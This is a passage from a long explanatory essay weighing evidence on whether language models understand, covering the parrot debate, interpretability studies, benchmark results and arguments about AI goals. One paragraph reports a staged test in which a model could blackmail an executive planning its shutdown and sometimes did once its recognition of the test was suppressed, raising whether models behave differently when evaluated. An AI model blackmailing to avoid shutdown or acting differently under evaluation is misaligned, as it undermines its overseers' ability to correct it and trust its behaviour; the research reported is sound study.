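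Bender has kept to her view as the models have improved. In a lecture to a Toronto children's hospital, Bender (2023) said that language models "only mimic language use, without understanding" and have almost no appropriate uses. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. They argue that fluent text leads us to imagine a mind behind it, and that because a program for producing text has no such mind, the apparent understanding is our own projection. People do project minds onto machines, and this explains why they would believe a machine understands whether or not it does. But projection doesn't explain how a program solves a problem that its user couldn't, because imagining a mind behind an answer doesn't make the answer correct.

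The slogan has also come to cover several claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts seven. One is that a language model is like the older programs that tallied which word tends to follow the last few. Others are that it lacks the right kind of internal process, that its skill will collapse in unfamiliar circumstances, that it can't revise its beliefs, and that it has no goals of its own. Another is that reasoning means being answerable to other people for what one says, which society doesn't currently expect of a chatbot. The last is that no evidence could ever show real understanding. According to the essay, critics who lose the argument over one claim often move to another without saying so.

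The essay treats the comparison with word-tallying programs as refuted, though one commenter doubted that the parrots paper ever made that comparison. The paper may mean only that a model trained on prediction alone gives each token a probability based on the text before it, which is true. But the model could get that probability by consulting a stored tally or by working something out, and "parrot" seems a fair description only in the first case.

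In Mind Matters, the software architect Brendan Dixon argues that words carry meaning, but models train on tokens, which are often meaningless fragments. For example, he splits "therapist" into "thera" and "pist". He says a model can gather only correlations between tokens, not meaning. It can find, for instance, that the tokens for "dog" and "cat" appear in similar places. He concludes that a model has no mind and cannot reason, because both require meaning.

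The premise about tokens is only partly true, since many common words are single tokens. More importantly, something made of meaningless parts can have a meaning. The letters of "therapist" mean nothing separately, but people can still read the word. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about pictures. A computer can store a picture of a red flower as ones and zeros, even though no single digit is red or shaped like a petal. Dixon himself says that models pick up patterns of patterns, including an author's voice, and that these correlations approximate meaning well enough to be useful. He could argue instead that correlations among words also fall short of meaning, but that argument doesn't depend on tokens and is much the same as Bender and Koller's.

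### Predicting a physics professor

Answers written for the general public begin with how much a good prediction can require. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an internet transcript in which a student interviews a physics professor, who thinks in silence and then answers. To predict the answer correctly from the earlier text, a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what they know and how they will apply it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model that could predict a physicist's answer the first time it appeared could reason about physics at least as well as the physicist.

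This argument is close to the octopus argument. Bender and Koller say that a system that doesn't grasp meaning will eventually predict badly, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that a system that keeps predicting well must have grasped something. If they mean the same kind of grasp, these claims are equivalent. The two sides disagree about whether training on text can ever produce a system that keeps predicting well. Searle rejects the claim itself, because the man in his room predicts a Chinese speaker's answers perfectly without grasping what they mean.

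The AGI Friday newsletter post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses another example from Yudkowsky and Soares to argue that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so a model's ability isn't capped by that of the people whose writing it learned from. Doctors facing a new disease note that a patient who farms bats arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. They can record this without understanding the disease, but someone who had to predict the fever before reading about it would need some theory of how the disease progresses.

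Both examples involve very good predictions, but real models predict imperfectly. An invented calculation shows why that matters. The usual measure of error in pre-training is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows as the probability shrinks. Suppose the professor's answer has 200 tokens, of which the physics determines only five and the rest are ordinary phrasing. The model gives each ordinary token a probability of 50% and each of the five 10%.

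| Change in the model | Reduction in total error |
|---|---|
| Probability of the 5 physics tokens rises from 10% to 90% | 11.0 |
| Probability of the 195 ordinary tokens rises from 50% to 53% | 11.4 |

In this case, predicting phrasing slightly better reduces the error more than mastering the physics does. Learning physics still reduces the error, and it becomes relatively more important once the easier gains have run out. But a model can have a respectable average score and still be poor at physics. It may also get the five tokens right by a shortcut, for instance because the same answer appears elsewhere on the internet in other words. Bender and Koller mention an early model whose good score on a reasoning test fell to chance once researchers changed the test so that certain words no longer gave away the answers. The professor argument shows what perfect prediction would require and gives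 a reason to expect better predictors to reason better, but we can't use it to judge how well a particular model reasons.

A separate answer, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that reinforcement learning has made current models more than predictors. In their example, ChatGPT might be able to predict that the most likely last word of a dirty joke is an obscenity, but it will often steer toward a different punchline because its developers trained it not to swear. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, published in The New Atlantis in 2024, similarly says that the departure from pure next-word prediction began with ChatGPT.

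This corrects the slogan, but it affects some of the skeptics' arguments more than others. It matters most to the octopus argument, because a program that marks a model's answers right or wrong gives the model information that isn't in the text, much as unit tests do. It doesn't affect the Chinese room argument, because the man in the room could follow the rules of a model trained by any method. When Piper explained the extra training in her article, some readers replied that it was only another layer on top of a machine that still basically runs on prediction.

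### What shaped a system and what goes on inside it

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that those readers' reply confuses levels of optimization, meaning that it mixes up the process that shaped a system with the thinking the system does. Evolution shaped human beings by favoring those who survived and reproduced. But a person doing a math problem is just thinking about math, not about sex or even about getting good grades to earn money to survive. A monk can take a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. In the same way, Alexander says, prediction shaped the language model, but the model's internal workings needn't be thoughts about which token comes next.

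His full comparison has several levels. Evolution built the human brain and AI companies build models, but neither writes in everything the system needs to know, so both systems rely on learning from experience. Models learn by next-token prediction, and Alexander says the brain's most powerful method is predictive coding, in which it constantly forecasts what its senses will report next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Both kinds of training produce knowledge and methods, which run on strange low-level machinery that neither a person nor a chatbot could describe by looking inward. He concludes that if AIs are next-token predictors, people are predictors of sense data, and that at the levels where people do more than predict, AIs do too.

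The comparison with the brain is the weaker part of the argument. Alexander says neuroscience increasingly treats predictive coding as a key organizing principle, but researchers still dispute how much of the brain's learning it explains. He calls the resemblance to next-token prediction very close but not exact, and admits that his example of the child is oversimplified. He also doesn't address Sutton's point that a child can act and see what happens, while pre-training offers only a record of what other people said. Some skeptics think nobody can learn about cause and effect properly without such experiments.

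The comparison with evolution doesn't need any theory of the brain, and it is enough to show that a model trained to predict text isn't necessarily just parroting. But it doesn't show that the model understands. Evolution also shaped jellyfish, which do no math, and people also built the old word-tallying programs to predict text. A system trained to predict text could contain a rich world model, a collection of shortcuts, or some of each, and researchers have to examine it to find out. Alexander cites a study of how a model tracks where a line of text should break, which found that the model uses an elaborate geometric method.

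### Adding ten-digit numbers

Addition is a simple case that memory can't explain. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, which make about 8.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> ordered pairs. If a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, it would have seen only about one pair in every 5.4 million, even if every token were, unrealistically, a different complete sum. If it had a trillion weights, each weight would have to store the answers to 81 million sums to hold a full table. So a model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers it has never seen, with no calculator attached, must be using some method.

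The method that schoolchildren learn is tiny by comparison, since it needs only a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. A system can handle an unlimited number of new cases by learning a short procedure that covers them. Bender and Koller leave out this possibility when they claim that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. For addition, training a system to predict text accurately rewards it for learning such a procedure.

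"Reliably" is an important condition, because shortcuts can get surprisingly far. A system could estimate the size of the answer and get the last digit from the last digits of the two numbers. It would come unstuck on sums like this one:

4,999,999,999 + 1,000,000,001 = 6,000,000,000

If the last digit of the second number were 0, the answer would be 5,999,999,999, so changing one digit at the far right changes every digit of the answer. Random tests seldom include sums this hard. A carry passes through a column only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens in 10 of the 100 possible cases. The chance that five particular columns in a row all pass a carry along is one in 100,000. A system that lost track of a carry after four columns could therefore get nearly all of a large random test right. To find out whether the system has the whole method, a tester has to choose hard cases on purpose.

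Even perfect addition wouldn't settle the argument with Searle, because he holds that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing", though it has a complete method for adding. The example does rule out the idea that the system only stitches together things it has read. But most of what people want from a chatbot is much less tidy than addition, and there may be no short method for answering a question about a friend's bad mood.

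The professor argument and the addition example are about what a system can do, and Alexander's argument is about how it does it. None of them addresses whether the system has experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject the link Searle draws between understanding and consciousness can hold that running a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. AGI Friday takes roughly this position. Its author thinks that modern models answer questions in ways that would prove understanding in a person, but considers it premature to credit current AI with any degree of consciousness.

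### What would change each side's mind

No conversation could convince Searle that a machine understands, because his argument already assumes that the machine converses perfectly. He would need evidence that it had physical powers equivalent to those that produce understanding in a brain. He compared this to finding out whether something without chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis. Getting that evidence would require a much better account of how brains produce understanding than anyone has. Such an account could also count against functionalism, if it showed that human understanding depends on some feature of living tissue that no program can reproduce.

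Bender and Koller's claims are easier to test, at least on a model trained purely on text. Such a model should fail when someone describes a new device and asks for help building it, or when a task requires it to match words to things it has never encountered. Bender and Koller also named a result that would seem to contradict their claims. Some researchers had trained translation programs on separate texts in two languages, without translated examples. If these programs became as accurate as ones trained on translations, that would suggest that meaning can be learned from form. But they added that this result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted like this, the claim is no longer about what machines can do. This is already true of Dixon's argument in Mind Matters, because he says it is impossible "by definition"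 for a model built on tokens to gather meaning.

People who credit models with understanding also have to say what would count against their view. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if models kept getting better at predicting text without getting better at really new problems. Alexander should become less confident if researchers looked inside capable models and found mostly surface associations where he expects a world model. All three should worry if a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes the names or adds an irrelevant detail, since a person who understood the problem would rarely fail for that reason. A few such failures wouldn't settle the question, because people make careless mistakes too. The failures would be stronger evidence if they kept occurring in the best models, on problems those models otherwise seemed to have mastered.

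## What experiments show about understanding in AI models

Researchers can test whether a model understands something by tracing how it reaches an answer, asking questions designed to expose shortcuts, or setting problems it is unlikely to have seen. All three methods have produced solid findings, but the findings support different conclusions. Tracing often shows that the model used a sensible method, trick questions often expose a gap in its understanding, and scores on new problems rose steeply in 2026.

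### A network that adds on a circle

The clearest example of a learned method comes from a network far smaller than any chatbot. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Clocks treat hours the same way, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

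There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as a system that had only memorized its examples would. They kept training, and after about 10,000 passes through the examples, accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

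Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the network had learned. It places each number on a circle. If 113 equal steps make one full turn, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 sits at 318.6° and 30 at 95.6°. Adding the angles gives 414.2°. A full turn returns to the same point, so this is the same position as 54.2°, where 17 sits.

The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, where *w* is the angle of one step:

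cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise. On a circle with small steps, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, whose steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic angle. The table shows the effect for 100 + 30 if all five circles count equally, though the real network gives some circles more weight than others.

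| Possible answer | Score on one circle with small steps | Total over the five circles |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.998 | −1.97 |
| 19 | 0.994 | −0.03 |

To check that the network depends on this method, the researchers removed the five frequencies that correspond to the circles, and its performance fell to chance. When they removed the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly. The cosine formula also accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores the network gave to possible answers.

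They also found that the improvement was less sudden than it looked. The circle method had been developing for a long time while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. The jump came when a part of the training procedure that penalizes large weights removed the memorized answers. For a while, the same network contained both memorized sums and a general method.

No programmer gave this network trigonometry, but it is tiny and can't do anything else with numbers. Networks also don't always learn the circle method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on the same task, reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn quite different methods for the same sums.

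Researchers can also miss a method that a network is using. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but earlier analyses found only a dense tangle of frequencies in them. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because the analyses used mathematics suited to addition. The network treats each number as a power of some base, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 is 5 modulo 7.

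### An Othello board inside a list of moves

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's pieces. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model on lists of moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The model learned to propose moves that were nearly always legal. The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity, and the probe was usually right. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's proposed moves changed to fit the new position. This suggests that the model was using a kind of world model to choose its moves, since altering a record of the board that it didn't use wouldn't have changed them.

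A model trained on Othello may not learn a complete picture of the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello models, then trained one further to draw the whole board. It often got squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its faulty board frequently matched those on the real one. They suggest that such models recover just enough of the board to work out which moves are allowed.

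They also gave five types of network small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the board position. A network that uses the board position should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position, and should tell different positions apart. Training on Othello made four of the five types more consistent when the position was the same, but barely changed the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. It made all five worse at telling different positions apart. They were especially likely to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves, which fits the idea that training on legal moves had taught them to ignore everything else about the position.

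### Tracing answers in a working chatbot

A commercial model is much harder to analyze, partly because each of its artificial neurons tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or the end of a rhyme. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested these links by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

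In one test, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorized the link from Dallas to Austin, or first worked out that the state is Texas. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the intermediate step, though the researchers also found a parallel shortcut that skipped it.

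The model also planned ahead. It completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and altering them at that point changed the ending. So although the model produces one token at a time, it had candidate rhymes before it started the line, rather than finding one near the end. The researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise in the others, or the copy may lack the relevant features.

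Some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's concepts don't depend on a particular language. The model uses much of the same internal machinery to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Anthropic reports that it shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. This would be hard to explain if models learned only which words follow which, since each language uses different words.

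When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two two-digit numbers, it estimates the total by one route, works out the last digit by another, and then combines the results. But when asked how it got the answer, it describes adding the columns and carrying the one. It has learned both how to add and how people explain addition, and its explanation doesn't describe what it did. People also misdescribe how they reach their answers, so this doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. It does mean that a model's explanation, even a good one, is weak evidence that it used the method it describes.

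Placing line breaks is a more mechanical task. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to judge whether the next word will fit, although the tokens it receives don't show their length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count as a position along a curve in a multidimensional space. It then twists this curve to compare the count with the line width. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander offers a rough explanation for the curve. A separate dimension for every possible count would take up too much of the model's capacity, while a single dimension would be too coarse, so the model uses about six.

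These studies show that particular mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues could satisfactorily explain what the model did on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Even those explanations leave out most of what the model was doing. Anthropic was also studying its own product, though this matters less for a claim like the one about Texas, which the researchers tested by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its answer changed.

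### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which examined newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. The researchers calculated how a small change in activity at one layer affects what the model writes at that point and later, and averaged the effects over a thousand passages. For each token, this gave the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that token at some point. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such effects, and use the name "J-space" for the activity it picks out.

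The lens often shows words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" showed up in the middle layers before the model answered 8. They replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", and the answer became 6. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out its working, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, which are the results of the three steps in order.

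Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 questions that need two steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the substituted concept 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time. The swap would show nothing about intermediate steps if it worked only because the spider pattern contains some of the pattern for "8", so the researchers also swapped the patterns for the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the spider before it worked out the number of legs.

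The researchers also tested whether different tasks use the same internal concept. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. This is one of the better cases, and it also appears in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Models may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may be bad at finding them.

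The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and most of what the model does seems not to need it. When the researchers suppressed it, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The J-space can also contain the model's assessment of its own situation. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and the model never attempted blackmail. It sometimes did when the researchers switched those patterns off. Switching them off could have disturbed the model in other ways, but it looks as though the model had recognized a test and behaved accordingly, which bears on whether a machine could deceive the people evaluating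 it.

The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses many. Anthropic says that an outside researcher, Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and now works at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work, assessed it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their questions led Anthropic's researchers to add to their own paper before publishing it.

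### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A teacher will usually assume that a student who can define a haiku correctly can also recognize one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is safe for people but not for language models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write haikus with the same mistake. A few well-chosen questions will therefore reveal the misunderstanding.

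"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts every relevant piece of text into valid (1) or invalid (0), and calls the correct one *f*\*. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that no human could answer correctly without having *f*\*. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but its own interpretation is not *f*\*. If models can do this, a good score on an exam written for people doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

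"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled in a blank in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognized this when asked. No ordinary human misunderstanding would produce all three answers.

To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

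| Task | Wrong answers, all seven models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | about 27% (guessing gives 50%) | about 23% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper's main figure, 0.55 in the first row, is on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so it doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. In another test, models produced either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. On the same kind of scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03.

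Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people who can define these concepts make the same mistakes. They give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, and some are convincing. But many students who know a game-theory definition would struggle to write an example that satisfies several conditions, and deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias partly takes judgment. So some of the failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks, though difficulty probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

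All seven models date from 2024 or January 2025, so we can't infer from the study's figures how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes. Newer designs don't necessarily avoid the problem. In a separate automated test in the study, models marked their own answers to questions they had written. o3-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o, despite being far more consistent in judging its own examples.

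### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits accurately enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with laws that also apply to tides and falling objects. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws by itself. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect.

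They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. If the model had based its predictions on something like this law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces. But when it was given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

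Using more data, the researchers had a program search for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. They ran the search on five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which is physically meaningless. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

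The test is harder than it looks because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The orbits therefore gave the model little information about the planets' masses, which the formula includes, while the comparison model was given the masses. This could explain why the first model got them wrong, but not why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the model could have calculated from the positions.

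The experiment shows that a model can make excellent predictions without finding the general law behind them. Good prediction is therefore weaker evidence of deep understanding, at least when a narrower method predicts the training data equally well. The experiment doesn't show that chatbots are ignorant of gravity, because it tested a small model trained only on coordinates, while chatbots are trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law.

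### The dispute over long puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a paper that newspapers widely reported as evidence that AI can't reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them how to solve the puzzle didn't help much.

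Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed a Claude model as co-author. It pointed out that the larger versions of one puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, have no solution, so the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. It also argued that models ran out of space to list their moves, and that they could write a short program to solve a large Tower of Hanoi when asked for a program instead of a list. Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about the river puzzle is correct.

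A longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even when it has enough space to write the answer out. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake only about 36% of the time, and at 99% it would almost never do so. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly could also lose track in a thousand moves. Failure on a long puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the method.

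A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025), partly supported both sides. It reran the river puzzle using only solvable versions, and models solved versions with more than 100 pairs of people. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still went wrong at around eight discs, even when they could work through the puzzle a few moves at a time. Eight discs take only 255 moves, so a shortage of space doesn't fully explain the failures. These results, too, are for models that have since been replaced.

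### Scores on new problems

More recent models have done well on tests built to resist memorization. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and then win. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score for a leading AI model was about 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

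On the day it published the 62.7% score, the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, records what has happened and passes on the model's moves. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which treats every company's model the same way, so it is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The 99.9% comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage which information the model still sees as the record grows.

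The 37-point gap suggests that much of GPT-6 Astra's difficulty was in keeping track of what it had already found out. Whether the higher score shows the model's own understanding depends on whether its software counts as part of the model. We let people use a notebook, and anyone who deploys the model can give it the software. The six-month rise calls for some caution because, although the hidden games were new to the models, by September developers had had time to practice on games of the same general kind.

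FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for a rise that large. In the functional sense, a system that can solve these problems understands a lot of mathematics.

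Open-ended research is a different kind of test because it doesn't start from a well-defined question with a single answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers in AI. The agents had the technical skill to do all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and although the original authors knew the questions best, they may be hard to please when a machine tackles their own question.

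### Why the results point in different directions

These findings are compatible if what a model has learned varies from task to task. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude used information about the language in both cases, but continuing the passage did not depend on the part of the J-space that the researchers had changed.

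The same happened with line breaks. While the model was breaking lines in the right places, the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and altering them changed the answer but not where the model broke its lines. A model can therefore rely on information in a familiar task even when that information isn't in a form that other tasks use. Something similar might explain how GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and then break it, though nobody has traced that failure.

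One network can also have two ways of reaching the same answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku reached Austin both through Texas and by a shortcut. A tester can't find out which route the model depends on by asking a question that either can answer. Training puts no pressure on a model to drop a shortcut that works on the training data, and results from the Othello models suggest that training can even favor a partial picture over a fuller one that predicts no better.

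The choice of tasks adds to the contrast. Anthropic's researchers wrote up the prompts they could explain, while Mancoridis and Vafa looked for failures. A program can check the results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, and developers can most easily improve a model by reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked this way. The research questions in Kirgis's study had no such check.

Whether current models have functional understanding depends on the area. They clearly have it in some areas, including ones where most people don't, and the claim that they only recombine remembered phrases doesn't fit the evidence from the swaps or from new mathematics problems. But skill at one task is weaker evidence of skill at a related task in a model than in a person. This makes models unreliable, and an unexpected gap could cause a dangerous plan to fail. That is a weak safeguard, though, because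 nobody knows in advance where the gaps are, and several of the gaps that researchers documented in 2025 were in models that developers have already replaced.

None of these experiments settles whether a model has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish experience from access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reporting and reasoning. They argue that the J-space serves some of the functions of access consciousness, and take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduced a small part of the work on an open model, likewise concludes that the results don't show whether the model has subjective experience. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude described what it was like to be itself in flatter, more mechanical language, but its descriptions of an imaginary person's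 experience changed in the same way.

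## Whether a system that cares about nothing can have a goal

A machine that understands enough to outwit people might still be harmless if it had no aims. People who raise this objection often accept that AI may become very capable, but they argue that nothing could matter to it, so it could never have a goal that conflicts with ours.

### Machines that don't give a damn

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made this case to general readers in her 2018 Aeon essay, *Robot says: Whatever*. She argued that computers lack needs and desires, and that this, rather than any shortage of intelligence, stands in the way of an all-powerful AI. The essay begins with a Henry James story about John Marcher, who is convinced that something marks him out from everyone else. It turns out that nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the woman who has been his companion for years. Boden says this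 sets him apart from other people and makes him like an AI system. Asked whether robots would take over, she wrote that "they certainly won't want to". The New York Times quoted that line in its obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025).

Boden traced human goals to needs, such as those for food, safety, company and respect. A man queuing for rye bread may want to eat it, paint it or use it in a religious ritual, depending on everything else he cares about. A program has no such needs or concerns. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it felt no satisfaction. Boden also held that we can always explain a computer's goals by some person's goals, so the people who make, sell or use it are responsible for what it does.

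The philosopher John Haugeland put this more bluntly in a 1979 essay, which *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* cites for the line that "computers don't give a damn". Haugeland was explaining why computers would struggle with ordinary language. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes, retells one of his examples. A dog frightened a friend's pet rat, which ran up the leg of her jeans, so she "sheepishly" lowered her jeans in public to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose correctly only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing, and that seeing this required a self that could be awkwardly compromised.

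The prediction about translation hasn't held up. Language models now translate stories like this well and can explain the embarrassment when asked, though few people would say the models can be humiliated. Haugeland's defenders could reply that the models borrow from text by people who can be. They may be right, but they would then be accepting that a machine can translate such stories without caring about anything.

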